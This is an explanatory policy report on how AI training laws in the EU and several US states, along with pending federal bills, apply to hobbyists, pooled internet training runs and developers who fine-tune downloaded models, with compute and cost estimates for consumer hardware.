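# Enforcing AI training laws against hobbyists and against developers who train abroad

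## Which AI training the law covers

An artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires its abilities during training. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer usually starts with random weights, runs huge amounts of text or images through the model, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The result is a file, and anyone who has it can run the model, copy it or train it further. A model is called open-weight if its developer lets anyone download that file.

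The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have attached legal duties to AI training, and members of Congress have proposed more. These laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, in some places, submit to audits; very little in them forbids training. To enforce these duties, a government must be able to find the developer and punish a breach, which is doubtful for hobbyists and for firms that train offshore. Hobbyists train or modify models outside any firm or institution, usually at their own expense and often on consumer hardware such as a gaming PC. Firms that train offshore do so outside the law's territory, whether to avoid the law or for an unrelated reason.

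### Why the laws count arithmetic

Nearly all of these laws sort developers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one multiplication or addition. People confuse this total with FLOP per second, which chip makers use to quote speeds.

A simple formula gives a good estimate for the kind of model behind today's chatbots:

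training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the model's prediction (a multiplication and an addition), then about four more per parameter to work out how each should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

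Multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the share of that peak they achieve, and the length of the run gives the same total. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40% of it, take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

A developer can do both calculations before training begins, which is their main appeal to lawmakers. Lawmakers worry about what a model will be able to do, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and revenue and user numbers come later still. The legal texts rely on this, because a duty that begins on the first day of training needs a trigger that developers can calculate that day. Under the EU AI Act, a provider (the person or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's upper compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The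 U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most powerful models, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained such a model or "initiated the training" of one.

Compute also costs money, so a high threshold picks out rich developers without any official having to judge whose models are dangerous. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for general models at 10²⁶ operations, and the state laws use the same figure. However, a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve.

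### Coverage, detection and penalty

Whether the law can be enforced against a developer depends on three separate questions: whether the law applies to the developer, whether the authority can find out what the developer did, and whether it can enforce a penalty.

California's frontier law does not apply to a student in Sacramento who trains a small language model on a gaming PC. The state's attorney general will never fine her under it, but that is not evidence of whether the attorney general could enforce a law that did cover her. The frontier law may well apply to a foreign company that announces a model far above the threshold and sells it to Californians, but the state would have trouble collecting a fine because the company's people and bank accounts are elsewhere. If a developer within reach of a court secretly rented enough machines for a run of that size, the difficulty would be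 detecting the run.

The distinction matters because the remedies are very different. A legislature can close a gap in coverage by amending a definition. Better detection requires information from chip sellers, cloud companies, websites or informants. To impose a penalty, the authority needs a person it can summon or property it can seize. Counting every home-trained model as a failure of enforcement makes the authorities seem powerless, when in fact the law does not cover most of these models.

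The law can also cover a developer without making it liable to fines. California gives every frontier developer certain duties, but its civil penalty clause covers only large ones. A small start-up that used investors' money to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to give the state a transparency report and prompt notice of serious incidents, but would face no civil penalty under that clause if it didn't. The FRONTIER Act's penalty clause for the same duties covers every frontier developer.

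### The thresholds in December 2026

The table is current as of the start of December 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts all three state laws as enacted. The last three rows are proposals.

| Law or bill | Status | Compute threshold | Who has duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, amended July 2026 | 10²³ FLOP indicates a general-purpose model; 10²⁵ creates a presumption of systemic risk | Providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for systemic risk | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
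| California SB 53 | Enacted | More than 10²⁶ | All frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, since amended | More than 10²⁶ | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | More than 10²⁶ | Frontier developers; heavier duties, including outside audits, above a revenue floor | $3 million for a repeat violation |
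| FRONTIER Act (July text) | House bill, under revision | More than 10²⁶ | All frontier developers; two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Frontier models | Frontier developers | Civil penalties; government can block release |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Most advanced models | Developers, who need approval before release | Government can withhold approval |

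The California, New York and Illinois laws are similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by a US data policy think tank, puts their common threshold at 10²⁶ operations and finds a revenue test only in the definition of a "large" frontier developer. Developers of every size must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, covering matters such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document setting out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. In California, large developers' release reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois require large developers to keep current filings on their ownership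 with a state agency, which makes those firms fairly easy to detect because they have to identify themselves.

The FRONTIER Act would turn much of this into federal law. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), its sponsors introduced it on 23 July and the House referred it to committee. An earlier discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which the Future of Privacy Forum analysed, excluded developers with revenue of $50 million or less from its definition of a frontier developer. The July text replaced that exclusion with three tiers of duties. Any entity above 10²⁶ operations has the basic reporting duties. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large developer must also publish a framework, register and hire an outside auditor every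 year. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer must retain a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety work continuously.

Under the bill, each day of a continuing breach counts as a new violation, so a developer that withheld a required report for a month could owe $30 million. Failing to register costs a further $10,000 a day. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use in the face of an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan puts the penalty for disobeying a suspension at up to $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations. These figures date from July and may change, since Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of an updated summary on 19 November, with the full text still to follow.

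The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties in the areas it covered. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that neither the revised Act nor its two rivals would override stronger state laws. If that holds, a federal statute would add to the state rules in the table without replacing them.

The rival bills go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It also comes closest to regulating training itself, since it would let a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to keep within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the inputs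 to development. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties but gives no amounts, and neither it nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues gives a compute threshold. Both bills are aimed at frontier companies, but how reliably they exclude everyone else will depend on their definitions.

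### The European threshold

The EU AI Act has a much lower compute threshold and also considers what a model can do. Its main category is the general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. By the formula above, training a one-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens takes roughly that much compute. The figure is only an indicator. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took, while an unusually versatile model trained with less compute than the threshold can be.

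Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm across the EU, and requires its provider to also test the model, report incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

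Three exclusions matter to individuals, and each is narrower than it sounds.

The exclusion for personal use exempts people who use AI systems in a purely personal, non-professional activity, but it does not cover developing a model. The definition of "placing on the market" protects home developers instead, because the provider's duties apply only to a model first made available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free. Someone who trains a model and keeps it has not placed it on the market, and someone who posts a model online as a hobby probably has not either, though borderline cases of "commercial activity" are a matter of judgement. A company that gives a model away to attract customers is plainly engaged in commercial activity.

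The research exclusion covers models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research and development. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, whether the developer is a commercial laboratory or an amateur. This second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence need not keep the technical documentation or supply the information for downstream businesses. It still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption does not apply if the provider charges for the model or the model carries systemic risk.

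### What this means for the hobbyist

At a generous 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a good gaming card would need about 32,000 years to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and about 3,200 years to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Even 10²³ FLOP would take about 32 years. Pooling many machines shortens these times, and modifying someone else's large model raises a separate question, but none of the enacted laws in the table applies to a person training a model from scratch at home.

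Legislators intended to leave small developers out. In the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin praised the FRONTIER Act for focusing on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and leaving start-ups alone. Because the bill has a $1 billion spending test, its exclusion of students should not be considered a failure.

However, the exemption depends on size and hardly at all on who the developer is. California's definition covers any "person" who trains a frontier model, so it would include an individual with enough compute. The fines are also sized for companies, and few individuals could pay the maximum in either California or the EU. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a firm just over the state's revenue floor. The EU's maximum is €15 million or a share of turnover, whichever is higher, so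 an individual provider with no turnover could in theory be fined up to €15 million, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

General law, by contrast, has no compute threshold. Fraud, copyright infringement and the production of child abuse images are unlawful whether done on a laptop or in a data centre, so the law fully covers a hobbyist who commits them. The open questions are whether anyone will notice the violation and what the authorities can do about it.

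## What consumer hardware can train, alone and pooled

Most of a home computer's training speed comes from its graphics card, because drawing a video game and training a model both consist largely of multiplying and adding big blocks of numbers.

NVIDIA, the largest maker of such cards, rates its GeForce RTX 5090 at 209.5 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training. The card went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. NVIDIA also publishes a figure 16 times higher, 3,352 trillion, but that one applies to much cruder 4-bit arithmetic, and only when half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. At 40% utilisation, meaning that the card sustains 40% of its peak speed, a year of training gives:

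2.095 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The table applies the same 40% to other machines. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List* lists the fastest laptop version of the card at 1.8 quadrillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, or about 112 trillion in 16-bit. The last row, for comparison, is a server with eight NVIDIA B200 data-centre chips, each nearly 11 times as fast as the gaming card.

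| Machine | FLOP in a year | Years to 10²³ (EU general-purpose indicator) | Years to 10²⁵ (EU systemic risk) | Years to 10²⁶ (US state laws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top gaming laptop | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 70 | 7,000 | 70,000 |
| One RTX 5090 | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 38 | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| PC with eight RTX 5090s | 2.1 × 10²² | 4.7 | 470 | 4,700 |
| Server with eight B200s | 2.3 × 10²³ | 0.4 | 44 | 440 |

The eight-card PC is about the limit of what fits in a house. The cards alone would cost $16,000 at the launch price and draw 4.6 kilowatts. Running continuously, they would use roughly four times as much electricity in a year as an average American home. They would also have to exchange data through the PC's motherboard, which is far slower than the links inside a data-centre server, so 40% is optimistic for this machine.

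Other assumptions change the answer by a factor of about two. At 25% utilisation, the single card needs 60 years to reach 10²³ FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic instead, which doubles the card's speed and which some large developers already use for training, reduces the time to 19 years. Under either assumption, one card would still need far longer than a human lifetime to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 10²³ FLOP in nine months would take about 50 cards, or $100,000 worth. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take a data centre with about 50,000 cards, or $100 million worth.

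### Why memory runs out first

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text. A common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the card's 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP would train a 4.7-billion-parameter model on 94 billion tokens.

A model with 4.7 billion parameters is too large to train in the RTX 5090's memory by the standard method. That method needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for its latest correction, and twelve for a more precise copy and running averages of past corrections. The model therefore needs 75 gigabytes, and the card has 32. The limit is about two billion parameters, and less in practice because the intermediate results of each calculation also take up memory. Developers can store the running averages in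 fewer bits or move some of the data to the PC's main memory, but this usually reduces speed or accuracy.

In a year, the card could therefore realistically train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, on about 290 billion tokens. GPT-2 was trained on far less text, so the new model would be much better. It would still fall well short of Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released for free in 2023. That model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which required about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and would take the card 32 years.

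Low-budget projects match these figures. Nanochat, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in October 2025, is a complete recipe for a small chatbot. Its basic version has about 560 million parameters and costs $100 to train in four hours on eight H100 data-centre chips rented by the hour. Karpathy likened talking to it to talking to a kindergartener. The run comes to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the gaming card could do the same work in five or six days. The person paying for the run may well be a hobbyist, but the cloud company that owns the chips has a billing record.

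The difference between owning and renting matters more as the budget rises. Renting an eight-chip B200 server costs about $50 an hour, according to *Orion-100B*, Cruz's report on a training run by the company Macrocosmos. A training run of 10²³ FLOP on one such server would cost roughly $190,000 and take a little over five months. A wealthy enthusiast could afford that, and the resulting model would be large enough to count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines.

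### How fast the gap is closing

The times in the table assume that cards and training methods stay as they are. Both improve, and their gains multiply.

According to NVIDIA's specifications, its top consumer card reached 71.2 trillion FLOP per second in 2020 (the RTX 3090), 165.2 trillion in 2022 (the RTX 4090) and 209.5 trillion in January 2025 (the RTX 5090). That is almost a threefold gain in a little over four years, or roughly 28% a year. Most of the gain came between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 4090. The RTX 5090 is only 27% faster than the RTX 4090 and draws 28% more power, so speed per watt did not improve.

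Training methods have improved much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that better techniques and data cut the cost of developing a model to a third each year. Its example is the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, the best open model of its time, which took a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3.

Together the two rates make a home card about 3.8 times more useful each year, so a hobbyist facing a 38-year run would finish sooner by waiting for a better card and better methods. If *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly gain, the plan that finishes soonest always ends with a run lasting 1/*g* years, which is about nine months at a gain of 3.8. Epoch AI also gives about nine months as the longest that a training run of any size makes economic sense. A hobbyist who wanted the model that 10²³ FLOP can train today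 would finish soonest by waiting just under three years and then training for nine months.

The same reasoning gives a date for larger models. What 10²⁵ FLOP buys in December 2026 is about 3,800 times beyond a year on one card. The number of years until a card catches up is the logarithm of 3,800 divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain, which comes to 6.1 years at a gain of 3.8. A year-long run starting in early 2033 would then produce a model as good as a 10²⁵ FLOP model of today. The date depends heavily on the rate:

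| Yearly gain from better methods | Cards improve 28% a year | Cards stop improving | Matching 10²⁶ FLOP, cards improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2035 | 2038 | 2038 |
| 3× | 2033 | 2034 | 2034 |
| 5× | 2031 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 10× | 2030 | 2030 | 2031 |

A rate above 3× is plausible, because AI systems have begun to find improvements themselves. For its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the company Prime Intellect tested 18 leading models on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. In under nine days, the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cut the starting recipe's steps by about 17%, to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. The test is weak evidence about the overall rate because it involved one small model and one part of the recipe, but the model was the size that hobbyists train.

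Memory limits could push these dates back. By 2033 a card improving at 28% a year could do about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Under the 20-token rule, that compute would go into a model with 10 billion parameters, which needs 160 gigabytes to train. The memory of NVIDIA's top gaming card grew only from 24 to 32 gigabytes between 2020 and 2025, and at that pace it would reach about 50 by 2033. Some of the best recent methods also need more memory. DeepSeek v3 saves compute with a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token, but all 671 billion parameters still have to be stored. A hobbyist would get less than the full 3× from such methods, so dates in the early 2030s look too early unless gaming cards get a lot more memory.

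These dates are for reaching a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a home model that in 2033 matches a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today would be far behind the best models of 2033. It would still fall below the EU's lowest compute threshold, since its actual training compute would be about an eighth of that amount.

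### How training over the internet works

Pooling many machines is the other way to get past the limits of one card, but communication between them is the difficulty. In an ordinary data centre, each chip works on its own share of the text, and all the chips then combine their corrections before any of them takes the next step. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they do this several times a second.

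Home internet is far too slow for pooled consumer hardware to train a model like DeepSeek v3. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of training it at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each update would take eight days to exchange, and the full run needs about 235,000 updates, so training would take around 5,000 years.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way round this in 2023, called DiLoCo. Each machine trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps, up to 500 in their experiments, then sends the others only the difference between its copy and the version it started from. The machines average these differences, apply the result to the shared model and start another round. Because the copies drift apart while they train separately, the final model is slightly worse than one trained in the normal way.

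Compressing the difference saves even more. Covenant-72B, the largest run so far by compute, used this method (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each machine divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The machine kept what it didn't send and added most of it to the next update, so that small corrections accumulated until they were large enough to be sent.

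Machines in the Covenant run trained alone for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over connections no faster than a good household one, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, a late-2024 run that used an earlier version of the method on a model one-seventh the size, the figure was 82%.

Bandwidth is therefore no longer the main obstacle, but two others remain. The first is that adding machines brings diminishing returns, because more copies of the model drift in more directions. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one machine to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and that a run on 10,000 machines would need roughly six times as much compute as a data centre for the same result. The second obstacle is again memory. Every participant in a run of this kind must hold the whole model, and at 16 bytes per parameter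 Covenant-72B needs about 1.2 terabytes, the memory of 36 gaming cards.

### Who has taken part

The organisers of Covenant-72B expected each participant to bring at least eight B200 GPUs. Cruz, who works on a competing system, puts the price of eight at $50 an hour, which comes to $36,000 a month. Cruz writes that the run was open to anyone "in the protocol sense but emphatically not in the participation sense".

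| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 machines with eight H100s each | Approved participants |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Machines on Nous Research's Psyche network | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 machines at a time, most with eight B200s | Anyone with the hardware |
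| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 single A100s in five US data centres | Macrocosmos only |

None of these runs used gaming cards. Supporters of INTELLECT-1 could not use their own hardware at first. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* explained that they rented H100s through the organiser's platform for around $20 an hour.

Covenant-72B is by far the most successful of the four. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, joining and leaving freely, and the organisers' software paid them for useful work through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. A checking program measured usefulness by testing whether each update improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text, which exposed people who copied someone else's update. On average,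 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the program accepted about 17 of them. The run must have lasted about 80 days, judging by the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report. Renting the machines whose updates were accepted would have cost around $1.6 million.

Covenant-72B is about as good as a well-funded data-centre model from 2023. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scores 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which took nearly twice the compute. It does worse than Llama 2 on some tests of common sense. The two models were trained on different text, so the comparison is loose, but pooling plainly did not ruin the model. The earlier runs scored lower, with INTELLECT-1 at 32.7% and the first Consilience checkpoint at 24.2%, which is about what guessing among four answers would give.

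Orion-100B has more parameters but was barely trained. Macrocosmos stopped after two days to save money, having used 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about three months' work for one RTX 5090. The run matters because it split the model into 16 consecutive sections and gave each machine only one, so no participant had to hold the whole model. The machines pass their intermediate results along the chain. This normally requires moving a lot of data at every step, so Macrocosmos compressed the results 64-fold. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one building.

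Splitting the model is the most likely way for gaming cards to join a large training run, but so far it has worked only on a small scale. Pluralis Research trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters through a network of volunteers, according to Epoch AI. Macrocosmos plans to add consumer machines last, after mixed hardware, interruptible rentals and untrusted participants, and Cruz acknowledges that its existing network for home computers needs more work before it is fast enough. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) train each section of the model separately, so that a worker needs only a few gigabytes. Their small test model came close to an ordinary one, but in simulations of an unreliable network, quality fell sharply once fewer than about 60% of updates arrived in time. Home computers are unreliable in this way because people switch them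 off or use them for games.

Hobbyists do not always need to pool their hardware. In CrowdGPT's community project *Crowd-v1*, members download an untrained model with about 657 million parameters and train it together. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one RTX 5090 could do in a week.

Home machines may be more useful later in a model's development. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer trains it on the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts takes most of the computing time, and machines can do it separately, using a copy of the model that is a few training steps old. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. For a later, larger run of the same kind, the company went back to a central cluster.

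### How large a pooled run could get

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. The decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller, and would need five and a half years to catch up if both trends held. A more recent decentralised run, Covenant-72B, used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, which came about 16 months earlier. That is also growth of about fivefold a year, so the gap to the largest models did not close between the two runs, though two runs are too few to establish a trend.

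The best precedent for mass participation is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins fold. At its peak in 2020, it had about 280,000 graphics cards and a combined speed of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that speed would give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That is too high as a forecast for training. As Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) caution when they make the same comparison in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, protein simulations divide into independent jobs, and training does not. At 40% utilisation, the total drops to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the sixfold penalty for 10,000 machines would reduce it to the equivalent of little more than 10²⁴ FLOP in a data centre.

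Volunteers also gave their computers to Folding@home for medical research during a pandemic. An AI project would more likely have to pay people, as Bittensor does. Payment can attract far more hardware than volunteering. Epoch AI values the machines behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion and calculates that the same sum spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But people who invest on that scale buy specialised equipment and put it in warehouses with cheap power, as Bitcoin miners have done, so the network would resemble an AI company with scattered sites more than a group of hobbyists.

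BlockEDEN.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), from a company that sells blockchain services, reported in April that people on the network behind Covenant-72B planned to train a trillion-parameter model in about four weeks. At Covenant's average pace, the network would perform 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. That is enough to train an ordinary model of that size on only 28 billion tokens, compared with 20 trillion under the 20-token rule. The plan would need hundreds of times more computing power, or a design that uses a small part of the model at a time.

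Well-funded developers are in a different position because they can buy as many data-centre chips as they like and place them anywhere. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that training on dispersed hardware is feasible even at the scale existing laws cover, though costs climb steeply at the highest thresholds. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* had raised the same worry soon after the veto of SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier law. It treated an AI training project run on volunteers' computers, like Folding@home, as conceivable but unlikely, which still seems right given the evidence since then.

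### Who the developer is

Covenant-72B generates text and its training compute exceeded the EU's 10²³ FLOP indicator for general-purpose models, so it presumably counts as one and should have a provider. At least 70 participants supplied the computing power, and the Bittensor network recorded them only as account numbers, which can change hands.

Covenant AI, the company that organised the run, is the obvious candidate for provider. It developed the software and selected the training text. It lengthened the schedule when participation fell, and changed a central setting when progress stalled late in the run. It then fine-tuned the model itself and released it under an open-source licence. In *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report, the company calls the project "our first large-scale 72B LLM training run". Under the Commission's guidelines, when a consortium develops a model, the coordinator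 is usually the provider. If the release counts as a commercial activity, Covenant AI would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but the open-source exemption would remove most of its other obligations.

Participants look more like suppliers than developers. They ran the organiser's software on assigned text, using machines they owned or rented, and were paid for it. A cloud company does much the same for its customers and is not generally considered the developer of their models.

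The American definitions are more open to argument because they cover a person who "trained" a model as well as one who "initiated the training", and each participant in a pooled run literally did some of the training. If the compute of the whole run counted towards each participant, a run above 10²⁶ FLOP would create dozens of frontier developers. If only their own share counted, the organiser might be the only one. The second reading fits the purpose of the laws better, since only the organiser could write a safety plan or report on the finished model. No court has had to choose between the two readings, and the largest run in the table is 200 times too small to raise the issue.

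All of this depends on there being an organiser. Kryś and colleagues call training "decentralised" only if it has no central coordinator, and "distributed" if one company spreads its own run over several sites. They wrote in 2025 that no system was fully decentralised, though several start-ups were aiming for it, and that success would leave "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* advertises its Psyche network as "censorship-resistant" because a blockchain coordinates the machines and no single server has to stay online. But Nous Research is an identifiable company with investors, and it approved the participants in its main run.

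BlockEDEN.xyz reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor after the Covenant-72B run, and that the remaining participants renamed their part of the network and carried on without it. A regulator that had dealt only with Covenant AI would have had to start again with a looser group, some of whose members were anonymous.

Such a group can be held liable even if it has no leader. In 2023 a federal court in California ruled that Ooki DAO, a trading platform governed by the votes of anonymous token holders, was a "person" that could be sued, and fined it about $640,000. Nobody came to court to defend it. Collecting such a fine can be difficult when the members are unknown.

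Even the most open of these runs relied on ordinary businesses. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, a large American internet company, and the finished model is on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Both companies have addresses, lawyers and customer records, so authorities could contact them even if it were unclear who the developer was.

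## Modifying and running downloaded models at home

Hobbyists seldom have a reason to train a model from scratch, because they can download far better ones for free. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-32B, a model with 33 billion parameters, in April 2025 after training it on 36 trillion tokens. The training took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a single RTX 5090 graphics card would need 2,700 years to perform. The same card can run a compressed copy of the finished model, which is about 18 gigabytes and downloads in under half an hour on a 100-megabit connection.

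Running a model leaves its weights unchanged, so it is not training. The owner can change how the model behaves, for example to make it write in a certain style or handle a specialised subject better, by continuing its training from where the original developer stopped. This is called fine-tuning, and it needs little data because the weights already encode grammar, general facts and much else.

### What fine-tuning costs

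Adjusting every parameter of a model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, the same as training it from scratch. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters, would need 128 gigabytes, four times what the RTX 5090 has.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, gets round this. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added numbers, called an adapter. A model's weights are arranged in large grids, or matrices. For each matrix W, the method adds the product of two thin matrices:

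new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The method works because the change that fine-tuning makes to a matrix is usually simple enough for two thin matrices to approximate.

A rank-16 adapter applied throughout Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million parameters. The frozen original weights take 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the adapter takes another 0.7 gigabytes at the full 16 bytes per parameter. Both fit on the card with room for intermediate results. Storing the frozen weights in about four bits each saves enough memory to fine-tune models of around 30 billion parameters on the same card. The finished adapter is a file of about 84 megabytes, which its maker can share separately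 from the model.

The method also saves some arithmetic. Ordinary training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two of which work out the corrections to the weights. Frozen weights need no corrections, so about four remain. Suppose a hobbyist has 10,000 example answers of 500 tokens each and runs through them three times, for 15 million tokens in all:

4 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

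At 40% utilisation, the RTX 5090 finishes in 95 minutes and uses about 25 cents of electricity. Home software is often less efficient, but even at half that speed the job takes just over three hours.

Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That would cost about $1.4 million at the rental price used above for a B200 server. The fine-tuning run used 1.5 million times less compute. Someone who preferred to adjust every parameter could rent the same server for $50 and finish in well under an hour.

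### How far home models trail the frontier

Epoch AI has measured how capable a model can run on a single gaming card. It first worked out the largest model that fits. With weights compressed to about four bits each, a 40-billion-parameter model takes up 20 of the RTX 5090's 30 usable gigabytes. Another 6.6 hold the model's record of the text it is working on, and about two go to other software. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open-weight models below that size and another to those of the best models of any kind, and measured the average time gap between the lines.

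| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A broad exam, harder than the original MMLU | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

For example, the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B in July 2025 with a score of 74% on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, when it was among the best models in the world. By July 2025 the best score was 87%, so the home model was well behind the best models of its time.

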